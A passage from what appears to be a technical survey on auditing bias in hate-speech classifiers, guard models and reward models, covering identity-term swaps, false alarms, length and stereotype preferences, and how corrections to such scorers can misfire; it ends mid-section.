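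Other results suggest that the models do not follow that rule consistently. All four models mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck cases. In 24 of them, the target was an individual or a group without protected status, as in "You are human garbage", and the models labelled the text hateful. If an individual target were enough to make abuse non-hateful, they would have labelled these cases correctly.

The search phrases may also exaggerate the contrast. Those counted as signs of a personal reading included "toward a woman", but the published list has no matching phrase for Muslims or immigrants. Wang and Song treat the reasons as the models' stated criteria and do not assume that they describe how the models computed the label.

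### Adding a definition to the prompt

A model might miss abuse of women because the prompt did not specify which groups are protected. To test this, Wang and Song repeated the experiment with HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and hardly changed for GLM.

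The two larger reductions were not statistically significant. The 95% interval for DeepSeek runs from a 4.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase, so the definition could have closed most of its gap or none of it. Hy4's gap clearly remained.

The definition had a much clearer effect on statements about immigrants, whom it does not mention. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 statements it had caught before, and the reason in its output was that the definition did not list immigrants. This reason is more credible than the ones about women, because changing the prompt changed the labels in the way the reason implies.

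### False alarms that came from different sentences

GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but this comparison doesn't control for the sentences. In the templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

Much of the original gap came from sentences that exist for only some groups. HateCheck has 132 such templates, 81 of which contain slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people. Flagging them still harms the people who use them, but it does not show that the model reacts to the name of the group. Most other gaps in false alarms also shrank towards zero once these templates were excluded, but the gaps in missed abuse persisted. With only 96 harmless templates, though,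 a small difference could easily go undetected.

Comparing groups cannot reveal errors that affect all of them equally. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. The curves for such sentences can be flat and still lie on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Tests of trained moderation classifiers

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to five commercial moderation services: OpenAI's, Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's, and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant groups and swapped them in two sets of sentences, which gave 25,738 sentence pairs from the synthetic templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from HateXplain, a dataset of real posts.

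Terms for most marginalised groups produced higher hate scores than terms for dominant groups, but the size of the gap varied by group and service. The gap was most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people, whose terms scored higher in every sample and on every service. The term "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than terms for white people. Amazon's service showed the largest gaps, for Muslims and Jews, but those gaps disappeared in sentences that were already hateful.

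Gaps were generally larger in harmless sentences. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the upper limit on the score, which leaves little room for an identity term to raise it further when the rest of the sentence is hateful. The effects might be more similar on a log-odds scale.

The published results are mean gaps for each group and service, so they don't show whether a term raises the score in some sentences and lowers it in others. The means varied more for the real posts than for the synthetic templates, which the researchers attribute to the real posts' richer context. The sample of real posts was also smaller, which by itself makes the means less stable.

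In a separate test with Shapley values, words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the largest contributors to false alarms. The researchers also classified a sample of 928 false alarms by hand. In that sample, 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but only 6% of Perspective's were neutral sentences that the service apparently flagged because they named a group.

### Why comparisons of different texts can disagree

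OpenAI's service appeared to be the least biased when Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms, but the most biased of four commercial services in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, by Achara and Chhabra (2025). Achara and Chhabra compared how often each service flagged comments about different groups, and the largest gaps concerned sexual orientation. But the comments about each group were different, and those about one group may have contained more abuse. The researchers tried to account for this by also comparing comments with a similar attitude towards the group, but the sentences still differed.

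Google's service had almost no gap between groups in Achara and Chhabra's study, but it also flagged a larger share of comments than the other services, and a service that flags nearly everything will treat all groups alike. The study used a threshold of 0.5 and found that raising it to 0.7 made some results fairer and others less fair.

Audits of open classifiers face a similar problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models on web sentences that at least one content filter had already flagged. The guard models flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people:

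| Guard model | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The researchers did not swap terms within a fixed sentence, so the gaps could reflect the rest of each sentence. The results for regions show how large this effect might be. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. A simple blocklist of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, so many of them probably contained sexual language. That could explain the high rate even if the region's name had no effect. Putting another region into the same sentences would test this directly.

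Two students also reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged. This suggests that the guard models flag too much, although the researchers chose many of the 500 because the systems disagreed on them.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Words other than group names can also trigger a classifier. The benchmark XSTest contains harmless prompts with words that often signal danger, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model wrongly flagged 4.8% of these harmless prompts.

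Another benchmark, NotInject, has harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of attempts to hijack a chatbot's instructions. In tests by *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), several guard models made more false alarms as the number of trigger words increased:

| Guard model | One trigger | Two triggers | Three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
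| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |

The false-alarm rate of another model, Granite, rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three, while ShieldGemma made no false alarms. Each column covers different prompts, so the rows don't show how a model's response to a single prompt changes as triggers are added. An auditor could test that by adding trigger words one at a time to the same harmless prompt. The counts are also small. Qwen3Guard's 3.54% represents four prompts, and Llama Guard 3's 0.88% represents one.

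Harmless prompts alone cannot show whether a classifier understands the words in context, because a classifier that never flags anything would score perfectly on NotInject. The opposite test keeps the alarming words but changes the intent, and with it the correct label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) builds its training data from pairs of this kind. It divides harmful requests into detailed subcategories and generates a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, education or defensive security. Because the alarming words appear in both the harmful and harmless requests, they give the classifier little help in distinguishing them.

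These pairs change more than one term. A journalist's request may differ from a criminal's in tone and level of detail, and a classifier could learn those differences instead of the intent. On average across seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The comparison with other guard models does not isolate the effect of the pairs, because the models also differ in size and in their other training data.

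Paired tests also let auditors distinguish kinds of error. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) edited unsafe images just enough to make them safe. When vision-language models made a mistake on a pair, they most often labelled both images safe, less often labelled both unsafe, and least often reversed the two labels. For text, labelling both versions safe would suggest that a classifier overlooks harmful intent, and labelling both unsafe would suggest that it reacts to vocabulary.

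### Exchanging pronouns in responses to reward models

For reward models, an experiment can change the term in the response and keep the prompt the same. The arbitrary score level of each prompt then cancels out when the responses are compared. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* does this with WinoGender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations. One prompt is "The technician told the customer that", and the response begins with "he", "she" or "they" and completes the sentence.

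One column of the table shows how often "she" scored higher than "he" in 240 pairs. The other columns use only the 120 pairs in which the pronoun refers to the occupation. They give the mean gap across occupations, with positive values favouring "she", and the mean size of the gap regardless of direction. Each reward model has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Reward model | "She" scored higher | Mean gap | Mean size of gap |
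|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 27% | −0.873 | 1.253 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | −0.107 | 0.293 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 51% | −0.000 | 0.002 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 0.005 | 0.072 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 65% | −1.175 | 26.975 |

For Skywork, the mean gap is about 70% of the mean absolute gap, so most of the preference is in one direction. For Eurus it is only 4%, because gaps in favour of "he" for some occupations almost cancel gaps in favour of "she" for others. On its own, the Eurus result would be a clear case of an average hiding opposite preferences in a reward model.

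Changing the batch size reversed 2% to 20% of the WinoGender comparisons, depending on the model, with Eurus, InternLM2 and ArmoRM the most affected. Because there are only two pairs per occupation, this numerical noise could produce much of the apparent disagreement between occupations. The INF-ORM result is less vulnerable to noise, and its mean signed gap is 37% of its mean absolute gap, which also implies substantial cancellation.

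The wording of the prompt also affects which term a model favours. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence raised the share of pairs in which Skywork favoured "she" from 27% to 39%. Across the five models, the instruction reversed between 9% and 32% of the comparisons.

### The effect of "was" and "were"

Replacing "she" with "they" sometimes forces a second change, because "she was" becomes "they were". This happened in 34 of the 240 pairs, and three reward models responded differently to those pairs:

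| Reward model | "They" beats "she", verb changes | "They" beats "she", other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 71% | 50% |
| Skywork-8B | 76% | 54% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 59% | 38% |

INF-ORM favours "they" in one group of sentences and "she" in the other. The overall figure of 41% for "they" hides this reversal. The rule that separates the groups is easy to read, but it concerns grammar rather than gender. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the pronoun's case. An auditor who reported only the average would partly be measuring a preference for "were" over "was".

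Length cannot explain these results, because the three versions of each sentence have the same number of tokens for every model's tokenizer.

### Opposite preferences by type of stereotype

The same study used StereoSet, in which a short context precedes a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence. These sentences differ in several words, so the test is less controlled than an exchange of pronouns. But StereoSet labels each pair by the type of stereotype, which provides ready-made subgroups. For Skywork, the results were as follows:

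| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

Skywork tends to favour stereotypes about gender and profession and to disfavour those about race, although its overall figure makes it look neutral. The figure for religion comes from only 78 pairs and could be due to chance. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured stereotypes about gender, 12 favoured those about profession, and none significantly favoured the opposite in either category.

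ArmoRM showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in WinoGender, but it favoured the gender stereotype in about two thirds of the StereoSet pairs, more than any other of the five models in the pronoun table. The two tests measure different things, so a reward model can have no preference between pronouns and still favour a sentence that describes women in a stereotypical way.

To check whether length explained the StereoSet results, the researchers modelled the log-odds that one sentence beats the other as

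$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{difference in length},$$

where $\beta_0$ gives the preference between sentences of equal length. This changed the results by at most 0.11 in log-odds. Length was a greater concern in a second comparison, between stereotypical sentences and irrelevant ones, because the irrelevant sentences were shorter on average (6.6 words against 8.4). The researchers therefore repeated it with irrelevant sentences of matching length. The irrelevant sentence beat the stereotype in 10% of Skywork's pairs, compared with 13% before, so its shortness had not caused the low score.

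### Dialect changes many words at once

Changing a text's dialect takes more than one substitution. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on paired texts in African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English. They used rules to convert prompts and responses from an existing benchmark into African American Language. The models' rate of agreement with the benchmark's preferred responses fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the converted texts, and the drop was significant for 12 models.

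All 17 models also scored the converted responses lower than the mainstream originals. However, for 2,365 pairs in which people had translated African American Language into mainstream English, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American Language version the higher average score, although the difference was significant for only nine.

One possible explanation is that reward models favour original texts over translations. The mainstream version was the original in the first set, while the African American version was generally the original in the second. Speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of the rule-based conversion at 3.01 out of 5 on average. The two sets also came from different sources, and the second had no prompts, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right. Translating texts in both directions would help separate the effect of dialect from that of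 translation.

### Exchanges that alter the meaning

Hartmann and colleagues state that exchanging terms assumes that the terms don't carry different connotations and that a term for a marginalised group doesn't interact with its context in a special way. The second assumption is awkward for an audit of heterogeneity, which looks for such interactions. An auditor has to distinguish interactions that exist in ordinary language from those the scorer has added.

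Some HateCheck results illustrate the difficulty. "That woman" is a common way to refer to one person, whereas "that Muslim" draws attention to their religion. A threat against "that woman" may therefore seem less clearly aimed at a group, even though HateCheck labels both versions hateful. This could explain some of the missed statements, but not Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening". An auditor could compute the excess error separately for templates about individuals and templates about whole groups. Human judgements would still be needed to decide whether any remaining difference is justified.

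The choice of terms also limits the conclusions. Wang and Song compared women with six other targeted groups, not with men, so their results do not show how the models treat abuse of men. Different words for one group can have different effects. In the commercial services, the average gap was 0.24 for "gay" but 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. An audit that used only one of these terms would misrepresent how the services treat the group.

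Short artificial sentences make it easier to swap one group term for another, but they leave out much of the context in which people mention these groups. Among the real posts in HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled hate speech, which left few harmless ones to test. Many real sentences also refer to the group in other ways. If a post mentions Ramadan, replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" produces a sentence that few people would write. An auditor can leave such posts out, but the test then covers fewer of the situations in which people talk about their own religion.

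## Scores and human ratings observed on unedited responses

An auditor can collect existing responses, score them unedited and plot the scores against a feature such as length. This needs only one score per response and no rewriter. Every point on the plot also comes from a realistic text, whereas rewriting a response or swapping one of its terms creates text that might never have occurred otherwise.

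The drawback of comparing unedited responses is that longer ones usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too. Reber and colleagues found much larger length effects with this method than with their double rewrites. A developer who always keeps the highest-scoring response can still use the scores to check whether that response tends to be long.

### Pooled and within-prompt trends

If the data contain several responses to each prompt, an auditor can measure two trends. The pooled trend ignores the prompts and fits one line through all the points. The within-prompt trend compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this constructed example with three responses to each of three prompts:

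| Prompt | Shortest response | Middle response | Longest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert miles to kilometres | 50 words, reward 1.0 | 100 words, reward 0.5 | 150 words, reward 0.0 |
| Give a recipe for soup | 200 words, reward 2.5 | 250 words, reward 2.0 | 300 words, reward 1.5 |
| Explain the causes of a war | 350 words, reward 4.0 | 400 words, reward 3.5 | 450 words, reward 3.0 |

Within each prompt, the reward falls by 1 point per 100 words. But a line fitted to all nine data points rises by 0.8 points per 100 words, and the pooled correlation between length and reward is 0.8. A developer who picked the response with the highest reward for each prompt would always pick the shortest, though the pooled trend would lead them to expect the longest.

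The pooled slope is a weighted average of two others:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = w\, b_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\, b_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $b_{\text{within}}$ is the slope within prompts, $b_{\text{between}}$ is the slope of a line through the three prompts' mean lengths and mean rewards, and $w$ is the share of the variation in length that lies within prompts. In the example, $w$ is 0.1, so the pooled slope is $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$. For a reward model, the slope between prompts may be meaningless, because the level of each prompt's scores is arbitrary.

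A safety classifier's scores can be compared across posts, but a trend in the pooled scores can still mislead. If long posts come mainly from a forum with a lot of abuse, the scores will rise with length even if length makes no difference within any single forum. The auditor can compare posts within each forum or topic instead.

Even the average within-prompt trend can hide prompts with opposite trends, and finding those prompts takes many responses to each. With five responses to a prompt and no true relationship between length and score, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of 0.5, so strong correlations in both directions will appear by chance.

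### Length in the reward models of 2023

By 2023, researchers had noticed that chatbots tended to write longer answers after reinforcement learning. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced this mainly to the reward models. They trained reward models on three datasets, generated eight responses to each test prompt, and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight. The table shows the mean correlation alongside how often the longer response was preferred in the training data.

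| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer response preferred in training data | Mean within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Votes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts that ask a model for good or bad answers | 63.1% | 0.67 |

Differences between prompts cannot explain these correlations. The correlations are also stronger than expected from the training data. If length and reward are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.72 means the longer of two responses gets the higher reward about 76% of the time. In the WebGPT training data, people preferred the longer response only 56% of the time. This comparison is rough because the test and training responses came from different sources.

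Singhal and colleagues found a possible reason by tracking how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair. Confidence was low for most pairs. The confident rankings usually favoured the longer response, and most of the confident mistakes were on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter one. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns in the data that were easy to learn.

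The published correlations are averages over prompts, so they do not show whether longer responses scored lower on some prompts. The reward models were also built on Llama-7B, a small language model from early 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current reward models.

### Five responses to each prompt in PiKa

*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of difficult prompts for training chatbots. GPT-4o wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. For preference training, the researchers labelled the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

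Yin and colleagues analysed 5,000 prompts with five responses each to check whether the reward model simply favoured long answers. The pooled correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The longest response scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than rejected ones (5,343 characters against 4,969). Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions.

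The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show whether length matters equally on every prompt. Two very different reward models could both choose the longest response 30.8% of the time:

- One has the same mild preference everywhere. Assuming a joint normal distribution again, a within-prompt correlation of about 0.28 on every prompt would be enough.
- The other always picks the longest response on 13.5% of prompts and ignores length on the rest.

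The second reward model has a severe bias on about one prompt in seven, and a developer would want to know which prompts those are. Yin and colleagues do not report within-prompt correlations, which could help tell the two cases apart. The correlation for any one prompt would be too noisy to interpret, since about 30% of prompts would show a negative correlation by chance under the first reward model. But with 5,000 prompts, the distribution of correlations would differ between the two cases.

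A within-prompt correlation of 0.28 would be much lower than those from 2023, but the responses are hardly comparable. PiKa's responses average about 1,300 tokens, while WebGPT's average 169. An extra sentence may matter less in a longer response.

### Fitting one curve of reward against length

A correlation cannot describe a reward that rises with length up to a point and then levels off. Two methods therefore fit a curve to the scores of unedited responses to try to remove the effect of length.

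Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of the response's underlying quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(|y|),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters in response $y$. They estimate the bonus at each length from the rewards of responses with similar lengths, giving more weight to the closest ones, and then subtract it. The method requires no retraining, and processing 300,000 scored responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

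The researchers tested several versions on 33 public reward models, using 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. The most accurate version first applies a fixed penalty per character. It reduced the mean absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02. It also raised the reward models' accuracy at identifying the better response by 3.11 percentage points on average, though four models became slightly less accurate.

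Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small neural network to predict the reward from the number of tokens alone. The fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. If this curve describes the bias correctly, a fixed penalty per word would be too weak for short responses and too strong for long ones.

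The same study shows how overall accuracy can hide a length preference. A reward model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people on 70.1% of test pairs. It agreed on 80.7% of the pairs where people had chosen the longer response, but on only 56.9% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. After the correction, these two figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, while overall accuracy hardly changed, at 69.8%.

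Both methods fit one curve for all prompts, so they assume that length affects the reward in the same way on every prompt. If length raises the reward on some prompts and lowers it on others, the fitted curve can be nearly flat, and subtracting it would leave both effects in place.

Huang and colleagues also assume that underlying quality is, on average, unrelated to length, so the method treats the whole trend as bias. If longer answers to difficult questions are usually better, the method will subtract some of the reward they deserve.

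A third problem is that the curves come from pooled data. In the constructed example with nine responses, subtracting the pooled line would reduce the pooled correlation to zero, but it would also steepen the slope within each prompt from −1 to −1.8 points per 100 words, so the reward model would favour short answers more strongly. A flexible curve could avoid this in the example, but only because responses to the three prompts don't overlap in length. Pooling could also have produced the bend that Zhao and colleagues found at 100 tokens, since very short responses may answer different kinds of prompt from longer ones.

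Huang and colleagues avoid the problem of score levels in one application, correcting GPT-4's judgements of pairs of responses. They fit the curve by predicting the difference in score from the difference in length, so each prompt's level cancels out. This still assumes that the curve is the same for all prompts. Zhao and colleagues mention a method by Bu and colleagues (2025) that relaxes this assumption by adjusting the reward according to the prompt.

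Zhao and colleagues also question whether the correlation between length and reward should be zero. People often rate detailed explanations above brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for a long answer. A reward model that learned these preferences would have length curves that differ between prompts, and removing these differences would make it worse.

### How people's preference for length varies

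An auditor needs to know how length affects people's ratings on different prompts to decide whether a reward model is right to treat length differently across them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants held up to seven conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people in 7,978 conversations.

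For response $j$ in conversation $c$, they modelled the rating as

$$s_{cj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_{cjk} + \mu_{m(j)} + \pi_{p(j)} + \varepsilon_{cj}.$$

The term $\alpha_c$ is the general level of ratings in conversation $c$. Estimating it separately for each conversation has the same purpose as centring an individual curve, because it leaves only comparisons that one person made between responses to the same prompt. The $x_{cjk}$ are twelve measured features of the text, and $\beta_k$ is the weight of feature $k$. The next two terms account for the language model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen, and the last term is random error.

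Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer than others in its conversation received 5.56 more points, with the other features held constant. This is a moderate effect, since the best and worst responses in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The table shows how four of the weights changed with prompt length, and how they differed between conversations on controversial topics and those with no set topic.

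| Feature of the response | Average weight | Change per standard deviation of prompt length | Change on controversial topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | +1.38 | +1.68 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | −0.25 | −1.43 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | −0.06 | +1.18 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | +0.25 | −0.54 |

People gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, and both changes are much larger than their standard errors. A reward model that gave length the same weight everywhere would therefore miss a real difference in what people prefer, although the difference is one of degree, since the extra weight on controversial topics is about 30% of the average weight. People also penalised refusals less on controversial topics. The changes for lists and headings could be due to chance.

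These weights are associations, because nobody edited the responses and the longer ones may have contained more information. Later in a conversation, when participants compared two responses from the same language model, the weight of length was a smaller but still clearly positive 1.84 points. PRISM's responses were short, with a median of 57 words, so the results may not apply to answers of several pages.

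People also differed in how much weight they gave to length. Measured relative to the spread of each person's ratings, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses when the other features are equal. This estimate depends on the statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that stable differences between people exist.

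Even if people differ in what they prefer, six conversations per person were too few to identify each person's preferences. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated that person's weights separately from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. For the same reason, an auditor can't reliably estimate a slope for a single prompt from a handful of responses.

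### When demographic information should change the answer

Ratings are a weaker guide for demographic terms, because raters may share the prejudices that the audit is meant to find. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* instead built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man, and labeled the pairs by whether that difference should affect the answer.

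| Label | Pairs | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Both prompts should get the same advice, in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | A correct answer has to differ | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if, for example, one version is factually impossible, the answers must name different people, or the attribute changes a health risk. Only 8% of the 1,144 pairs based on health questions were dependent.

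The labels help interpret the bonus described earlier, which the study's reward model gave to responses scored under the prompt they were written for. The bonus was about 0.15 points for gender and smaller for race. The researchers measured it on invariant pairs, where the user's race or gender gives no reason for a different answer. The same bonus could be desirable on dependent pairs, since a list of female filmmakers should score higher when the user asked for women.

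When the reward model scored identical responses under both versions of a prompt, it scored them higher with a white user in 69% of race comparisons and with a man in 74% of gender comparisons. The mean absolute difference was 0.51 points for race and 0.44 for gender, about twice the mean signed difference. The effect on the score therefore varied a lot from case to case, although part of this variation may only reflect each prompt's arbitrary score level.

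*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* acknowledges that people can reasonably dispute its labels. Domain experts helped write the labeling policy, but a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied it. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default, and a dependent label must specify the content that should differ. A stricter or looser policy would change which differences count as bias.

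### A test for calling a difference a fault

An auditor can combine these ideas into a test. The principle is to compare how much the scorer's reaction differs between two groups of prompts with how much people's reaction differs on the same responses. For a reward model and response length, the steps are:

1. Define the two groups with a rule fixed in advance, such as a region confirmed on held-out prompts.
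2. Collect several responses to each prompt, score them, and have people choose between pairs of them.
3. Multiply all the scores by one constant, chosen so that score differences predict the human choices as well as possible. This puts both on the scale of log-odds.
4. In each group, estimate how 100 extra words change the log-odds that a response wins, once according to the scorer and once according to people.
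5. Subtract one group's effect from the other's, for the scorer and for people, and compare the two results.

The table gives three constructed outcomes. Each pair of numbers shows the effect of 100 extra words in the first and second group.

| Groups of prompts | Scorer | People | Scorer's difference | People's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and sums | +0.6, −0.4 | +0.5, −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
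| Informal and formal wording | +0.6, +0.1 | +0.3, +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Detailed and brief questions | +0.3, +0.3 | +0.5, +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The scorer's reaction differs most between explanations and sums, but people's reactions do too, so most of that difference is justified. Its reaction also differs between informal and formal wording, which is a fault because human choices show no such difference. The scorer also wrongly treats detailed and brief questions alike. Its curves for them are parallel and their heterogeneity is zero, so an audit that checked only for heterogeneity would have missed this fault.

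Comparing the scorer with people requires many human choices. If people make 1,000 choices in each group and the differences in length have a standard deviation of 100 words, the 95% margin of error for people's difference is about 0.18. The gap of 0.2 between scorer and people for explanations and sums would then be only just distinguishable from zero. The margin would be wider if some choices shared a prompt, because they give less information than the same number of choices about different prompts.

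Unedited responses are suitable for this test even though their length is correlated with other properties. If longer answers contain more facts, the scores and the human ratings are still based on the same texts, so they can be compared. PRISM would be a convenient place to start. An auditor could score its responses with a reward model, fit Chen and colleagues' regression to the scores as well as the ratings, and check whether length gains as much weight on controversial topics in both.

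For demographic terms, the invariance labels replace the human choices. The expected difference is zero for invariant pairs, whatever raters prefer, and agnostic pairs can't show whether a score difference is right or wrong. The same approach works for a safety classifier if its content policy specifies which differences matter. In HateCheck, for example, a hateful template remains hateful whichever of the seven groups it names, so missing more abuse against one group than another counts as a fault.

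### Biases in human ratings

Human ratings are biased too, so a scorer can match them and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overestimate the factual accuracy of assertive responses and prefer responses that agree with them. In PRISM, people perceived longer responses as more factual, but the density of numbers and names had almost no association with how factual a response seemed. People may give length more weight on controversial topics because a fair answer has to cover several views or because a long answer merely looks balanced, and a reward model that copied either preference would match their ratings.

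The comparison is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the scorer treats two groups of prompts differently and people don't, more ratings of the same kind probably won't explain the difference, so the developer should look at how the scorer learned it. If people make the same distinction, the scorer may have learned it from them, and the developer has to decide whether the distinction is reasonable.

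Some evidence suggests that people's preferences about length are deliberate. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings. Asking raters to explain a particular choice is less informative. In PRISM, the importance people said an attribute had for their choice had a standardised association of 0.55 with how well they thought the response did on that attribute, but only 0.03 with the response's measured length.

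A stronger check is to have experts verify the facts in a sample of the same responses and then rate them. If the experts also give length more weight on controversial topics, the preference probably reflects something useful in the longer answers. If they don't, the original raters were probably responding to appearance, and the developer should not train a scorer to reproduce their preference.

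## What happens when scorers are corrected or used for training

When an audit finds a fault, the developer can adjust the scores, edit the scorer or retrain it. Most published corrections for reward models target an average effect, such as a general preference for longer responses. If the effect differs between prompts, removing the average effect can make the scores worse for some prompts.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points per 100 words on three quarters of prompts and subtracts 0.2 points on the rest. The mean slope is 0.25, so the developer subtracts 0.25 points per 100 words from every score, which makes the average effect of length zero. The slope falls to 0.15 on most prompts, but on the rest it steepens from −0.2 to −0.45, more than twice as steep. The heterogeneity $V$ doesn't change, because subtracting one curve from every individual curve moves their average by the same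 amount.

Safety classifiers have the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues found that the term "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average. Suppose a developer responds by subtracting 0.24 from the score of every text that contains the term. This corrects the score of a harmless sentence that the term had raised by 0.24. But a hateful sentence that scores 0.70 with or without the term drops to 0.46, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 now misses it.

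### Easy and hard items in RM-Bench

The RM-Bench benchmark separates the effect of content on a reward model's scores from the effect of style. Each item pairs a better response with a worse one, both written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. An item is easy if the better response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the worse response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that gives higher scores for length and formatting does well on easy items and badly on hard ones.

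In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used the benchmark to correct a reward model they had trained on 74,508 preference pairs. For each pair, they estimated how giving it more weight in training would change the model's loss on easy, normal and hard items. They then chose weights that should raise the loss on easy items and lower it on hard ones, and retrained the model. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

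They also tried a simpler scheme whose weights depended only on the difference in length between the two responses. The table gives the accuracy from one training run of each kind, with the mean of the three columns added.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.5% |
| Patterned | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% |

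Patterning lowered mean accuracy by less than one point, but it lowered accuracy on easy items by almost 14 points and raised it on hard ones by about 12. A developer who looked only at the mean would think the correction had done almost nothing.

Losing accuracy on easy items is not necessarily a fault. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three kinds of item, so some of the original 87.6% came from a style preference that happened to favour the right response. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better measure of the bias. It was 45.6 points with equal weights and 19.7 with patterned ones. With the length-only weights it was −25.7, so the model had started to favour plainer responses.

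The length-only model also lost 9.4 points on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, while the patterned model lost 1.5. Wang and colleagues did not tune the length-only scheme, so a milder version might do better.

### One correction on five kinds of prompt

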